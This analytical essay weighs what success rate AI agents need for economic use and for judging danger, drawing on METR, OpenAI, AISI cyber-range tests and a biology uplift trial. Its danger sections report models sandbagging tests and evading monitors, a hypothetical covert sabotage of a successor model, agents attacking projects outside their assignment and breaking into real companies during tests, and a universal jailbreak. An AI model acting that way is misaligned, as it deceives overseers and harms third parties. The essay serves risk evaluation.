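The contributors METR interviewed said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. People fail in routine work too, so a fair test compares the agent with the person who would otherwise do the job. Someone who demands a 99% success rate from an agent should ask whether the people now doing the job achieve it, since METR's skilled testers often failed.

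Suppose the $400 bookkeeper makes a $5,000 mistake in 2% of months. A month's accounts then cost $500 on average, including mistakes. An unattended agent that costs $20 a run can fail 9.6% of the time and match that. If each mistake costs $100,000 instead, the agent can fail only 2.4% of the time, so it has to be almost as reliable as the bookkeeper.

Accounting for human error doesn't quite make it worthwhile to use the agent that succeeds half the time and has a check that misses one failure in ten. Its average cost rises from $500 to $545 because the bookkeeper who redoes its failed work also makes mistakes.

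An AI agent and a bookkeeper with the same failure rate may also pose different risks. Firms know the mistakes bookkeepers tend to make and have designed their controls around them. Coey worries that AI may be uneven in an "alien" way that institutions aren't prepared for. Different bookkeepers working for a thousand clients are also unlikely to make the same mistake in the same month, whereas a thousand copies of one agent might all misread a new tax form. Employers could therefore reasonably want a better record from an agent than from a bookkeeper, at least until they know how the agent fails.

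### OpenAI's record of its own research

The best evidence from real work comes from OpenAI's figures on how its researchers use coding agents, updated on November 18, 2026. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

None of these rates is close to dependable, but the increases could matter a great deal in assisted work. At METR's $150 an hour, a three-hour task costs $450 in human labor. By the break-even rule, delegating it was worthwhile in March only if a run and its check cost less than about $104, and by October that limit had risen to $207. If the run and check cost $150, delegating the task would have lost money in March and saved money in October. OpenAI's researchers probably cost more than $150 an hour, which would raise both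 limits.

The rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI and TechRadar with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data. Some rows may overlap because the table includes both broad categories and specific tasks.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
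| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

A higher rate in this table doesn't necessarily mean an agent is more useful. An agent that overlooks a fault in a training run may waste a lot of expensive computing time, so 79% could be too low for unattended monitoring. Code that succeeds only 25% of the time could still be worth requesting if automatic tests easily expose the failures.

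The measurements have several weaknesses. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those were more often failures than successes, the published rates were too high. The task lengths were estimates of how long a person would take, since nobody had timed a person doing the same work. In the six months before the report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so a success in that data didn't necessarily mean the AI had worked unattended.

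OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the models if researchers learned what the agents do well, and it would fall if they grew more ambitious. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this problem, because a three-hour task can be easy or hard for an agent.

OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful despite these failure rates. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This is weaker evidence than purchases by an outside firm would be, because the researchers weren't spending their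 own money, the question was hypothetical, and OpenAI sells these agents.

Review could become a bottleneck. In the same data, researchers were running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per person per day. Someone who spent eight hours a day supervising that work would have only about ten minutes for each hour of agent time. Some of the work, such as watching a training run, may need very little attention. But researchers told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that people have to review closely before scaling it up. If each additional agent adds to the review backlog, research output won't grow in proportion to the number of agents.

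### Naam's 16-minute estimate

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam draws a much more skeptical conclusion from these data. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which has published a similar chart for its own work. He raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's raw data imply, to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests from researchers and for errors in the agents' tools. He describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the difference between the two companies may be smaller than it looks.

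Naam compares these figures with the 80% horizons predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times as long for Google (roughly six hours). He concludes that the charts are badly misleading about real work.

Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself. Naam's benchmark figures are predictions, whereas the longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his OpenAI figure, though Mythos Preview is an older model. METR also times people who are new to a project. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might work up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume that kind of expert, the choice of human alone could account for a tenfold gap, which would leave a factor of three or four to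 explain.

The tasks also differ. METR's are self-contained, whereas a researcher at OpenAI may type a vague request because trying again is easy. A classifier then judges the outcome from the record. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for unclear requests, but the right size of the correction is uncertain. Unclear requests are also part of ordinary work, so a firm estimating what an agent will do for its staff should count them, while someone studying the model's limits should exclude them.

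The choice of an 80% threshold has a large effect too. As a rough illustration, one can fit METR's formula to OpenAI's success rates on the two ranges of task length, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints:

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by about a third. The 80% figures are fragile because they extrapolate from tasks of over two hours to tasks of about 15 minutes. The October figure matches Naam's partly by coincidence, since he adjusted the success rates first. But the calculation shows how a proponent could describe the same four success rates as rapid progress while a skeptic described them as near-stagnation.

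Naam is right that records of real work are better evidence about economic impact than benchmark horizons. His figures give good reason to doubt that agents can already do a day's research unattended, but they don't show that agents have little economic value. An 80% success rate is far above break-even for a task whose results are easy to check, but may be far too low for one whose failures are damaging and hard to detect.

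### How far the demand for reliability holds

Marcus's demand for dependable reliability is sound when the economic claim is that agents will replace workers outright. Replacement usually means that nobody checks most of the output, so work with expensive failures requires success rates well beyond anything OpenAI reports. His demand is also sound for long chains of steps without intermediate tests. A 50% horizon is poor evidence that agents can replace workers or complete such chains.

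Claims about productivity, costs or the pace of research don't require dependable reliability, because people can profit from an agent that often fails. VentureBeat's *frontier models are failing one in three production attempts and getting harder* (2026) reports from Stanford's AI Index that 88% of enterprises have adopted AI, even though agents fail about one attempt in three on structured benchmarks. The failure rate comes from those tests, not from production use as the headline suggests. Adoption alone is weak evidence of impact, since a firm counts as an adopter even if it saves very little.

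METR's investigation of Anthropic challenges the skeptics more directly. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. If that is right, AI has already had a large effect on one kind of valuable work without being dependable on all of it.

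However, the attribution is uncertain. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic also had METR redact some of its most important evidence, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

For most economic claims, the total cost per accepted result, including human labor and undetected failures, is a better measure than the success rate. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time can be economical in one firm but not in another. For claims about unattended work, a high success rate still matters, and the firm should set the required rate based on how much a failure would cost and how often people fail at the same job.

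## Which standard to use for danger

Every failure of an unreliable agent hurts a firm that depends on it, but an attacker using the same agent may lose almost nothing when it fails. A single success is therefore the right standard for some threats, while others require an agent nearly as dependable as a good employee.

### When a rare success is enough

Suppose an AI agent succeeds at some harmful task in 1% of attempts. An employer would have no use for it. But an attacker who can keep trying cares about pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts:

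1 − 0.99^k

If an agent succeeds on 1% of attempts, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts and a 95% chance in 300. For any small success rate p, an attacker needs about 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of success and about 3/p for a 95% chance. If the agent were ten times less reliable, the attacker would need ten times as many attempts, which may not matter much if the attempts are automated.

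The argument depends on attempts being cheap, repeatable and independent, and on failures having no consequences for the attacker beyond the money spent. The price is the easiest of these to check. If an attempt costs $150 in computing, a 1% success rate means an average of $15,000 per success. That could be worth paying for a gang that holds companies to ransom, but it is far too much for someone who wants one person's streaming password.

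Independence is harder to judge. An agent that breaks into 1% of company networks on average might have a 1% chance against every network, like the erratic agent, or it might always succeed against the same 1% of networks, like the split agent. An attacker who uses a split agent to steal a particular company's secrets gains nothing by trying again. But an attacker who will rob any company can try 100 different ones and still has a 63% chance of finding a weak one.

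O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Many were of this indiscriminate kind, with automated attempts on systems exposed to the internet. The attackers used known vulnerabilities and common tools, but they could now try more quickly, persistently and cheaply.

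Some of them used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Nobody else can count a private user's failed attempts or cut off their access. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber tests.

When attackers depend on a model that a company hosts, the company's safeguards have to meet the dependable standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the other 8.5% got through at random, an attacker with ten tries would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. If they got through because a few prompts always work, anyone who found one could reuse it. The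 UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found such a universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert effort, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version.

Companies therefore watch for suspicious accounts and ban them, in addition to relying on refusals, so a failed attempt can prevent the attacker from trying again.

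### When failures get the attacker caught

Suppose that each failure has a chance d of alerting someone, and that an alert ends the attempts. Every attempt then has one of three results:

- It succeeds, with probability p.
- It fails and nobody notices, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d).
- It fails and someone notices, with probability (1 − p)d.

An unnoticed failure leaves the attacker back at the start, so only the other two results matter. The chance that success comes before capture is:

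p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The table gives this chance for several values of p and d.

| Success rate per attempt | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 92% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that succeeds 1% of the time is a serious threat if defenders notice one failure in a hundred, but a minor one if they notice half, because the attacker then gets only about two attempts on average. To have a 95% chance of eventual success, an attacker needs a success rate per attempt of 16% if defenders notice 1% of failures, and about 90% if they notice 50%. When detection is good, attackers therefore need agents that come close to the standard of dependable reliability.

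This protection is weaker if an alert ends only one campaign. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding against each well-defended company and moves on to the next one after being caught. After 50 companies, the chance of at least one success is back to about 63%. Detection stops such an attacker only if it leads to an arrest, a loss of access to the model or a fix that other companies adopt.

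Automated fraud and scans of the open internet belong near the left of the table, since few people investigate a failed scam email. Breaking into a bank with a round-the-clock security team belongs further right. Attempts to make a biological weapon are hard to classify because little is known about d, but each try takes materials and weeks of skilled work. Even a small chance of success could justify strong precautions against these attempts, because a single success might kill a great many people.

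An AI system that carries out a covert plan, such as sabotaging the training of its successor, may get only one attempt. A developer who caught it would presumably shut the system down and search every copy for the same behavior. If d is 100%, the chance of success is p, so a system that succeeds 1% of the time will almost certainly fail and give its developer a warning. A demonstration that works once in a hundred runs is therefore much less alarming for this threat than for fraud.

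That comfort depends on developers noticing failures and taking them seriously. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests undetected, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks. These results suggest that d could be well below 100%, though they aren't evidence that Astra would evade the monitors unprompted, because OpenAI had pushed it to do so. If d were 10%, a system with a 10% success rate would have a 53% chance of eventually succeeding.

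### Simulated attacks on company networks

The best public measurements of p for cyberattacks come from AISI. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

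A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in 3 of 10.

Three successes in ten runs prove that a model can complete this attack, since no model gets through 32 steps by chance, but they give a poor estimate of how often it will succeed. As in the earlier example, the 95% interval for 3 in 10 is 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10 it is 26% to 88%. These intervals overlap so much that the finished runs alone can't show that the newer version was better. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

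How much the uncertainty matters depends on the threat. An attacker with unlimited free attempts would need about 42 for a 95% chance of success even if the true rate were 7%, so the low end of the interval is already cause for concern. If defenders notice half of all failures, an attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is about one in eight at a 7% rate and nearly four in five at 65%. Ten runs are enough to justify concern about the first attacker, but not to determine how much concern the second warrants.

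The simulation, The Last Ones, also set d to zero, since it had no active defenders and a model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore said it couldn't be sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

AISI's next network, Zero Energy, was harder, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never had. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

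Twelve straight successes imply a success rate of at least 78% under the test's conditions, so whether to count a rare success hardly matters here. The conditions matter much more, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a configuration error gave them a better starting position than intended, and the network had automated protection but no security team to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying that the results don't provide evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team".

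The formula above leaves out the chance that a security team interrupts an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing and stopping the agent. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, and an attack that long would go unnoticed only about 1% of the time. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours, which raises the chance to about 20%, and its fastest run, at 5 hours 18 minutes, would have had a 57% chance. A real agent's risk of detection might be concentrated in a few moments instead of spread evenly over the attack. But the example shows how a faster model can be more dangerous even if its success rate, already near 100%, stays the same.

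Price is no longer much of a barrier in this setting. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with its predecessor, and the fastest run cost about $50.

### Why a trial can miss a rare effect

In cyber tests, software can attempt the whole task and try again for a few hundred dollars. Testing whether AI helps people do dangerous laboratory work is much slower. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet.

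Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This result is too uncertain to show whether AI helped. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small because success was much rarer than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. With about five successes in each group, one or two lucky people could hide a real effect or create a false one.

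The trial would have needed about 300 people in each group, by a standard approximation, for an 80% chance of detecting that doubling of the odds. If only 1% succeeded without AI, detecting an increase to 2% would take about 1,800 in each group. Yet that increase could matter enormously if success means producing a weapon. Trials that count finished projects may therefore be too expensive to run at the size needed to detect the effects most worth finding.

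Counting intermediate steps gives a trial more data. The AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked, but the steps aren't independent, since people who fall behind early tend to stay behind. In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers pooled all five laboratory tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but doesn't rule out there being none.

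Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants were novices, 40% of those given AI never uploaded an image for it to analyze, and the models are now more than a year old. A trial of typical users also provides little evidence about the few people who would get the most out of AI, whom a safety evaluator should worry about most.

### Accidents from rare errors

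In the cases discussed so far, a more reliable agent is at least as dangerous as a less reliable one. With accidents, the less reliable agent is more dangerous, because when an agent works for honest users and has access to their money, files or equipment, the harm comes from the runs that go wrong.

Suppose an agent makes a severe error, such as deleting a hospital's records, once in 100,000 runs. Someone who used it ten times a day would see one about every 27 years on average, and would reasonably call it dependable. But if all users together ran it ten million times a day, it would make about 100 severe errors a day. Halving the error rate wouldn't reduce that number if use also doubled.

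Testing for such rare errors takes a very large number of runs. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 300,000 runs without a severe error to show that the rate is below one in 100,000. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks and found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with no flags at all, 54,000 runs could show only that the error rate was below about one in 18,000. At ten million runs a day, a model could still make more than 550 severe errors daily.

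This is a good reason to monitor agents after release, as OpenAI says it does whenever outside users run Astra with tools. A monitor that stopped 99% of the severe errors in the example would cut them from 100 a day to one. It would stop far fewer if it tended to miss the kinds of error the agent tends to make.

Rates measured in tests may also differ greatly from those in ordinary use. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an AISI simulation in which Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside its assignment. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited it. The 0.4% rate can't be applied to all use of the model, because few users give an agent anything like this task. One sentence in the instructions also changed the rate by a factor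 of 30, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the instructions used in the test.

An accident can also involve an impressive success. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into other companies' systems during tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*.

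The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that the agents could break into a real company. It is also evidence that they couldn't be trusted to stay within a test, but one incident can't show how often agents go outside one. OpenAI later built a simulation to measure this, using the hardest tasks from the same test with decoy targets nearby. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, although a hundred tests without an attempt would still be consistent with a true rate of 3%. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used for released models at the time would have prevented the incident.

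On July 28 of the same month, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems through an anonymity network, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Fast detection limits damage, but some damage happens in less than a few minutes. In a statement on that summer's incidents, the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse said detection after the fact would not be enough.

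### Why safety decisions reverse the burden of proof

In most disputes about AI, the person who claims that a system can do something has to show it, but people making safety decisions often ask the developer to show that a system can't. This is partly because evidence for a capability is much easier to get than evidence against one. One properly checked success shows that the capability is present, while ten failures in a row don't rule out a success rate as high as 26%. An attacker with that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten more tries.

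Failures are also weak evidence about conditions that nobody tested. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind The Last Ones, found that models kept improving with more compute, with no plateau in the range tested. A model that fails with little compute may therefore succeed with more. Weak elicitation can also hide a capability. So can deliberate underperformance by the model, and in that case more runs won't help.

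A demonstration that relied on human help is weaker evidence that AI can replace workers, but the help doesn't make the risk of misuse any smaller, because an attacker may be an expert who can supply the hard step. An evaluator trying to rule out a danger should therefore give the model whatever tools, money and guidance a real attacker might have. AISI said that a person steering the agent could improve on its Zero Energy results, and it didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

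A negative result can also go out of date quickly. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete AISI's other simulated attack, on an industrial control system. By May, a newer version of the same model had completed it in 3 of 10 runs.

The other reason for reversing the burden is that the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let q be the probability that a model is dangerous, D the harm from releasing it if it is, and W the cost of holding it back if it isn't. Releasing it has an expected cost of q × D, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − q) × W. Release is the better choice only if:

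q < W / (W + D)

If releasing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, the developer should release the model only if the probability of danger is below 1%, and should wait if the model is only probably safe. If the two harms were equal, the limit would be 50%, and neither side would bear a heavier burden of proof. The case for caution therefore depends on how bad the outcome could be, and someone who thinks the harm would be modest can consistently reject it.

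### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied the reversed burden in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a top level called Critical. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

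On August 7, OpenAI announced that Astra had done so well in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification. OpenAI nevertheless paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

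By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Experts had found that the model could turn previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra two days later but limited access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

The definition of Critical says what a model "can" do without giving a success rate. OpenAI could therefore classify Astra without knowing how often its attacks worked, which seems right when an attacker can try repeatedly. The definition is demanding in other ways, since the model must succeed without human help and against "many" systems. How many is a matter of judgment, and the main examples in the announcement are one browser and one operating system.

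Critics of the "cannot rule out" standard can point out that no finite number of tests rules anything out. A thousand failures are still consistent with a success rate of 0.3%, and a longer attempt or a better harness might have worked. Taken literally, the standard would label every model dangerous, including those that plainly aren't, which would make the label useless. It would also keep useful tools from people who defend networks. Developers may also benefit from alarming claims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "fear-based marketing" as an effective way to justify keeping AI in a few hands, in remarks about Mythos that Transformer quotes. He made those remarks months before OpenAI's own announcement about Astra.

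Taken literally, the standard is useless, but a developer can make it workable by stating in advance what success rate it would tolerate and under what conditions. If it would tolerate a 1% success rate for a particular attack with a budget of $1,000, then 300 attempts at that budget without a success are enough to rule out the danger for practical purposes. Weak models can be tested more cheaply, because a model that repeatedly fails at easy steps required by every version of the attack is very unlikely to complete the whole attack, and testing those steps hundreds of times costs little.

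Judging danger by a model's best result works only if evaluators report the number of attempts. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once, which is a suitable measure for an attacker who can retry. In another set, neither Astra nor another model, Sol, solved any of the hardest "Elite" challenges. If each model had three tries at a challenge, its success rate on that challenge could still be as high as 63%.

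OpenAI didn't apply the standard literally either. It said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra because Astra had performed strongly, and it hadn't put the weaker Sol in that category. The uncertain status lasted 25 days and led to more testing, tighter security and some delay. This standard is much easier to defend when it leads to a few weeks of precautions than when it leads to a permanent ban.

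The weakest part of this reply is that the developer still decides which results are strong enough to cause concern and which safeguards are good enough for release. Transformer made this complaint about GPT-5.5, arguing that the model might or might not be safe and that no developer should decide that itself. A tolerated success rate would constrain OpenAI more if someone else set it, or at least if OpenAI published it before running the tests.

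## How long dependable performance takes to follow a first success

There is usually a delay between an agent's first success at a task and the point when a firm can leave an agent to do it unsupervised. The longer this delay, the more the choice of standard matters. Suppose an agent first gets a month's books right in 2027. If dependable agents follow in 2028, the first success gives accounting firms about a year's warning to rethink their hiring. But if they don't arrive until 2045, the first success is a poor guide to bookkeepers' jobs over the next decade.

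If dependable reliability came a year after a first success, a proponent who counts first successes and a skeptic who waits for reliability would settle the same forecast only a year apart, which is a small gap between people whose expectations about AI often differ by decades. A delay of 18 years would be long enough that they would be making two different forecasts.

### Calculating the delay from time horizons

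METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate for software tasks. Suppose the 50% horizon has just reached some task length, and let R be the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon must grow by a factor of R to reach the same length. If both horizons double every D months:

delay = D × log2(R)

If the 50% horizon reaches eight hours while the 80% horizon is one hour, the 80% horizon has to double three times to reach eight hours. At four months per doubling, that takes a year.

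With the same doubling time, a ratio of 5 gives a delay of about 9 months and a ratio of 10 gives about 13 months. The formula also works for a 99% success rate if R is the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 99% horizon. That ratio is about 69 under Ord's constant hazard, which gives a delay of about 2 years, and about 1,160 under the declining hazard typical of AI models, which gives about 3.4 years.

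The doubling time is uncertain. METR put it at 196 days over the full series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the November 2026 update gives about 3.6 months. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters.

| Doubling time | 80%, ratio of 5 | 80%, ratio of 10 | 99%, constant hazard | 99%, declining hazard |
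|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 7 months | 10 months | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 4 months | 9 months | 13 months | 2.0 years | 3.4 years |
| 196 days | 15 months | 21 months | 3.3 years | 5.5 years |

The delays would lengthen if progress slowed. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) accounts for a sizable share of computing spending.

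The last two columns assume that the trend holds at 99%, which METR expects but nobody has measured. If an agent kept failing 2% of the time for reasons that further progress didn't fix, it would never reach 99%.

The formula also starts the clock at a 50% success rate, while a peak demonstration may come much earlier. On METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1, the odds of success on a given task are the 50% horizon divided by the task's length. If the horizon doubles every four months, the odds double every four months too. An agent that starts with one success in 20 attempts would then improve as follows:

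| Success rate on the task | Months since the rate was 5% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0 |
| 50% | 17 |
| 80% | 25 |
| 90% | 30 |
| 99% | 44 |
| 99.9% | 57 |

Someone who saw the one success in 20 would have about two years' notice before the agent became 80% reliable. But the economic effects would start sooner. With a $50 check that catches every failure, the bookkeeping agent broke even at a 17.5% success rate, which it would reach after eight months on this path. If an unnoticed failure cost $5,000, dropping the check would start to save money at a 98.8% success rate, after about three and a half years. The delay between a first success and economic impact therefore varies, because firms can start using an agent at very different success rates.

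### Whether the two horizons keep pace

The formula assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. If they don't, D should be the doubling time of the 80% horizon, since that is the one catching up. A commenter in the discussion of *metr time horizons now 10x year* notes that the two have historically grown at similar rates and asks why recent models differ. The 50% horizon was about 6 times the 80% horizon for GPT-4 and 4 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio rose above 10 for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, then fell to about 4 for Claude Mythos Preview. Some of this variation is probably an artifact of METR's fitted curve.

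Past models allow a crude test of the formula. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a ratio of 4, which implies a delay of eight months at four months per doubling. A year later, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, so the actual delay was probably somewhat longer than eight months. For Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was nearly five hours, the formula gives a delay of almost 14 months. But METR reported on Mythos Preview less than six months after Opus 4.5's release, and according to Naam, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours. The formula seems able to distinguish a delay of about a year from one of ten years, but it can easily be wrong by half a year or more.

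Records of real work suggest a longer delay. Naam found that the task length OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. In the rough fit to OpenAI's success rates in the section on economic impact, the 50% horizon was about eight times the 80% horizon, so the 80% horizon would have to double three times to reach it. That would take about 15 months if the 80% horizon doubled every five months, as the 50% horizon did in those data. At its own recent pace of doubling roughly every 20 months, it would take about five years. The slower pace comes from a fragile extrapolation, but it is a reason not to assume that the one-year delay in METR's tests applies to ordinary work.

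The delay can also be much shorter than a year. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs and, within about a month, in 6 of 10, although that is too few runs to establish that its true success rate rose.

Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, presumably at METR's usual 50% level. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a ratio between 5 and 10, 80% reliability on such tasks would follow between about August and November 2027. But models still fall short of people on tasks that require judgment, and the formula can't yet predict how long dependable performance on those tasks will take to follow a first success, until someone observes one.

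### The Princeton study of agent reliability

The main evidence against a short delay comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, in which researchers at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, GPT-4 Turbo, was released in early 2024, and the newest in mid-2026. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but the overall reliability score improved only slightly.

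The researchers tested agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also tested agents with reworded instructions, changed data formats, and artificial faults such as failed tool calls. They asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing, and used an AI model to judge whether the agents had broken any rules.

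From these runs they computed twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What it measures | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, actions and cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up under faults, new formats and rewording | Already near the maximum for faults and formats, with modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches actual success | Clear improvement in calibration, but mixed results at telling successes from failures |
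| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how badly | Markedly fewer violations |

Calibration means that an agent reporting 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time. A well-calibrated agent can still be unable to tell which attempts failed, for example if it reports 60% confidence on every task and succeeds on 60% of them. The ability to tell successes from failures, called discrimination, generally improved on τ-bench. It didn't improve noticeably on GAIA, and some of the most recent models were worse at it. This limits how far a firm could rely on an agent's confidence to decide which results to check.

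Outcome consistency is the measure closest to the dispute over repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at one task, its consistency on that task is:

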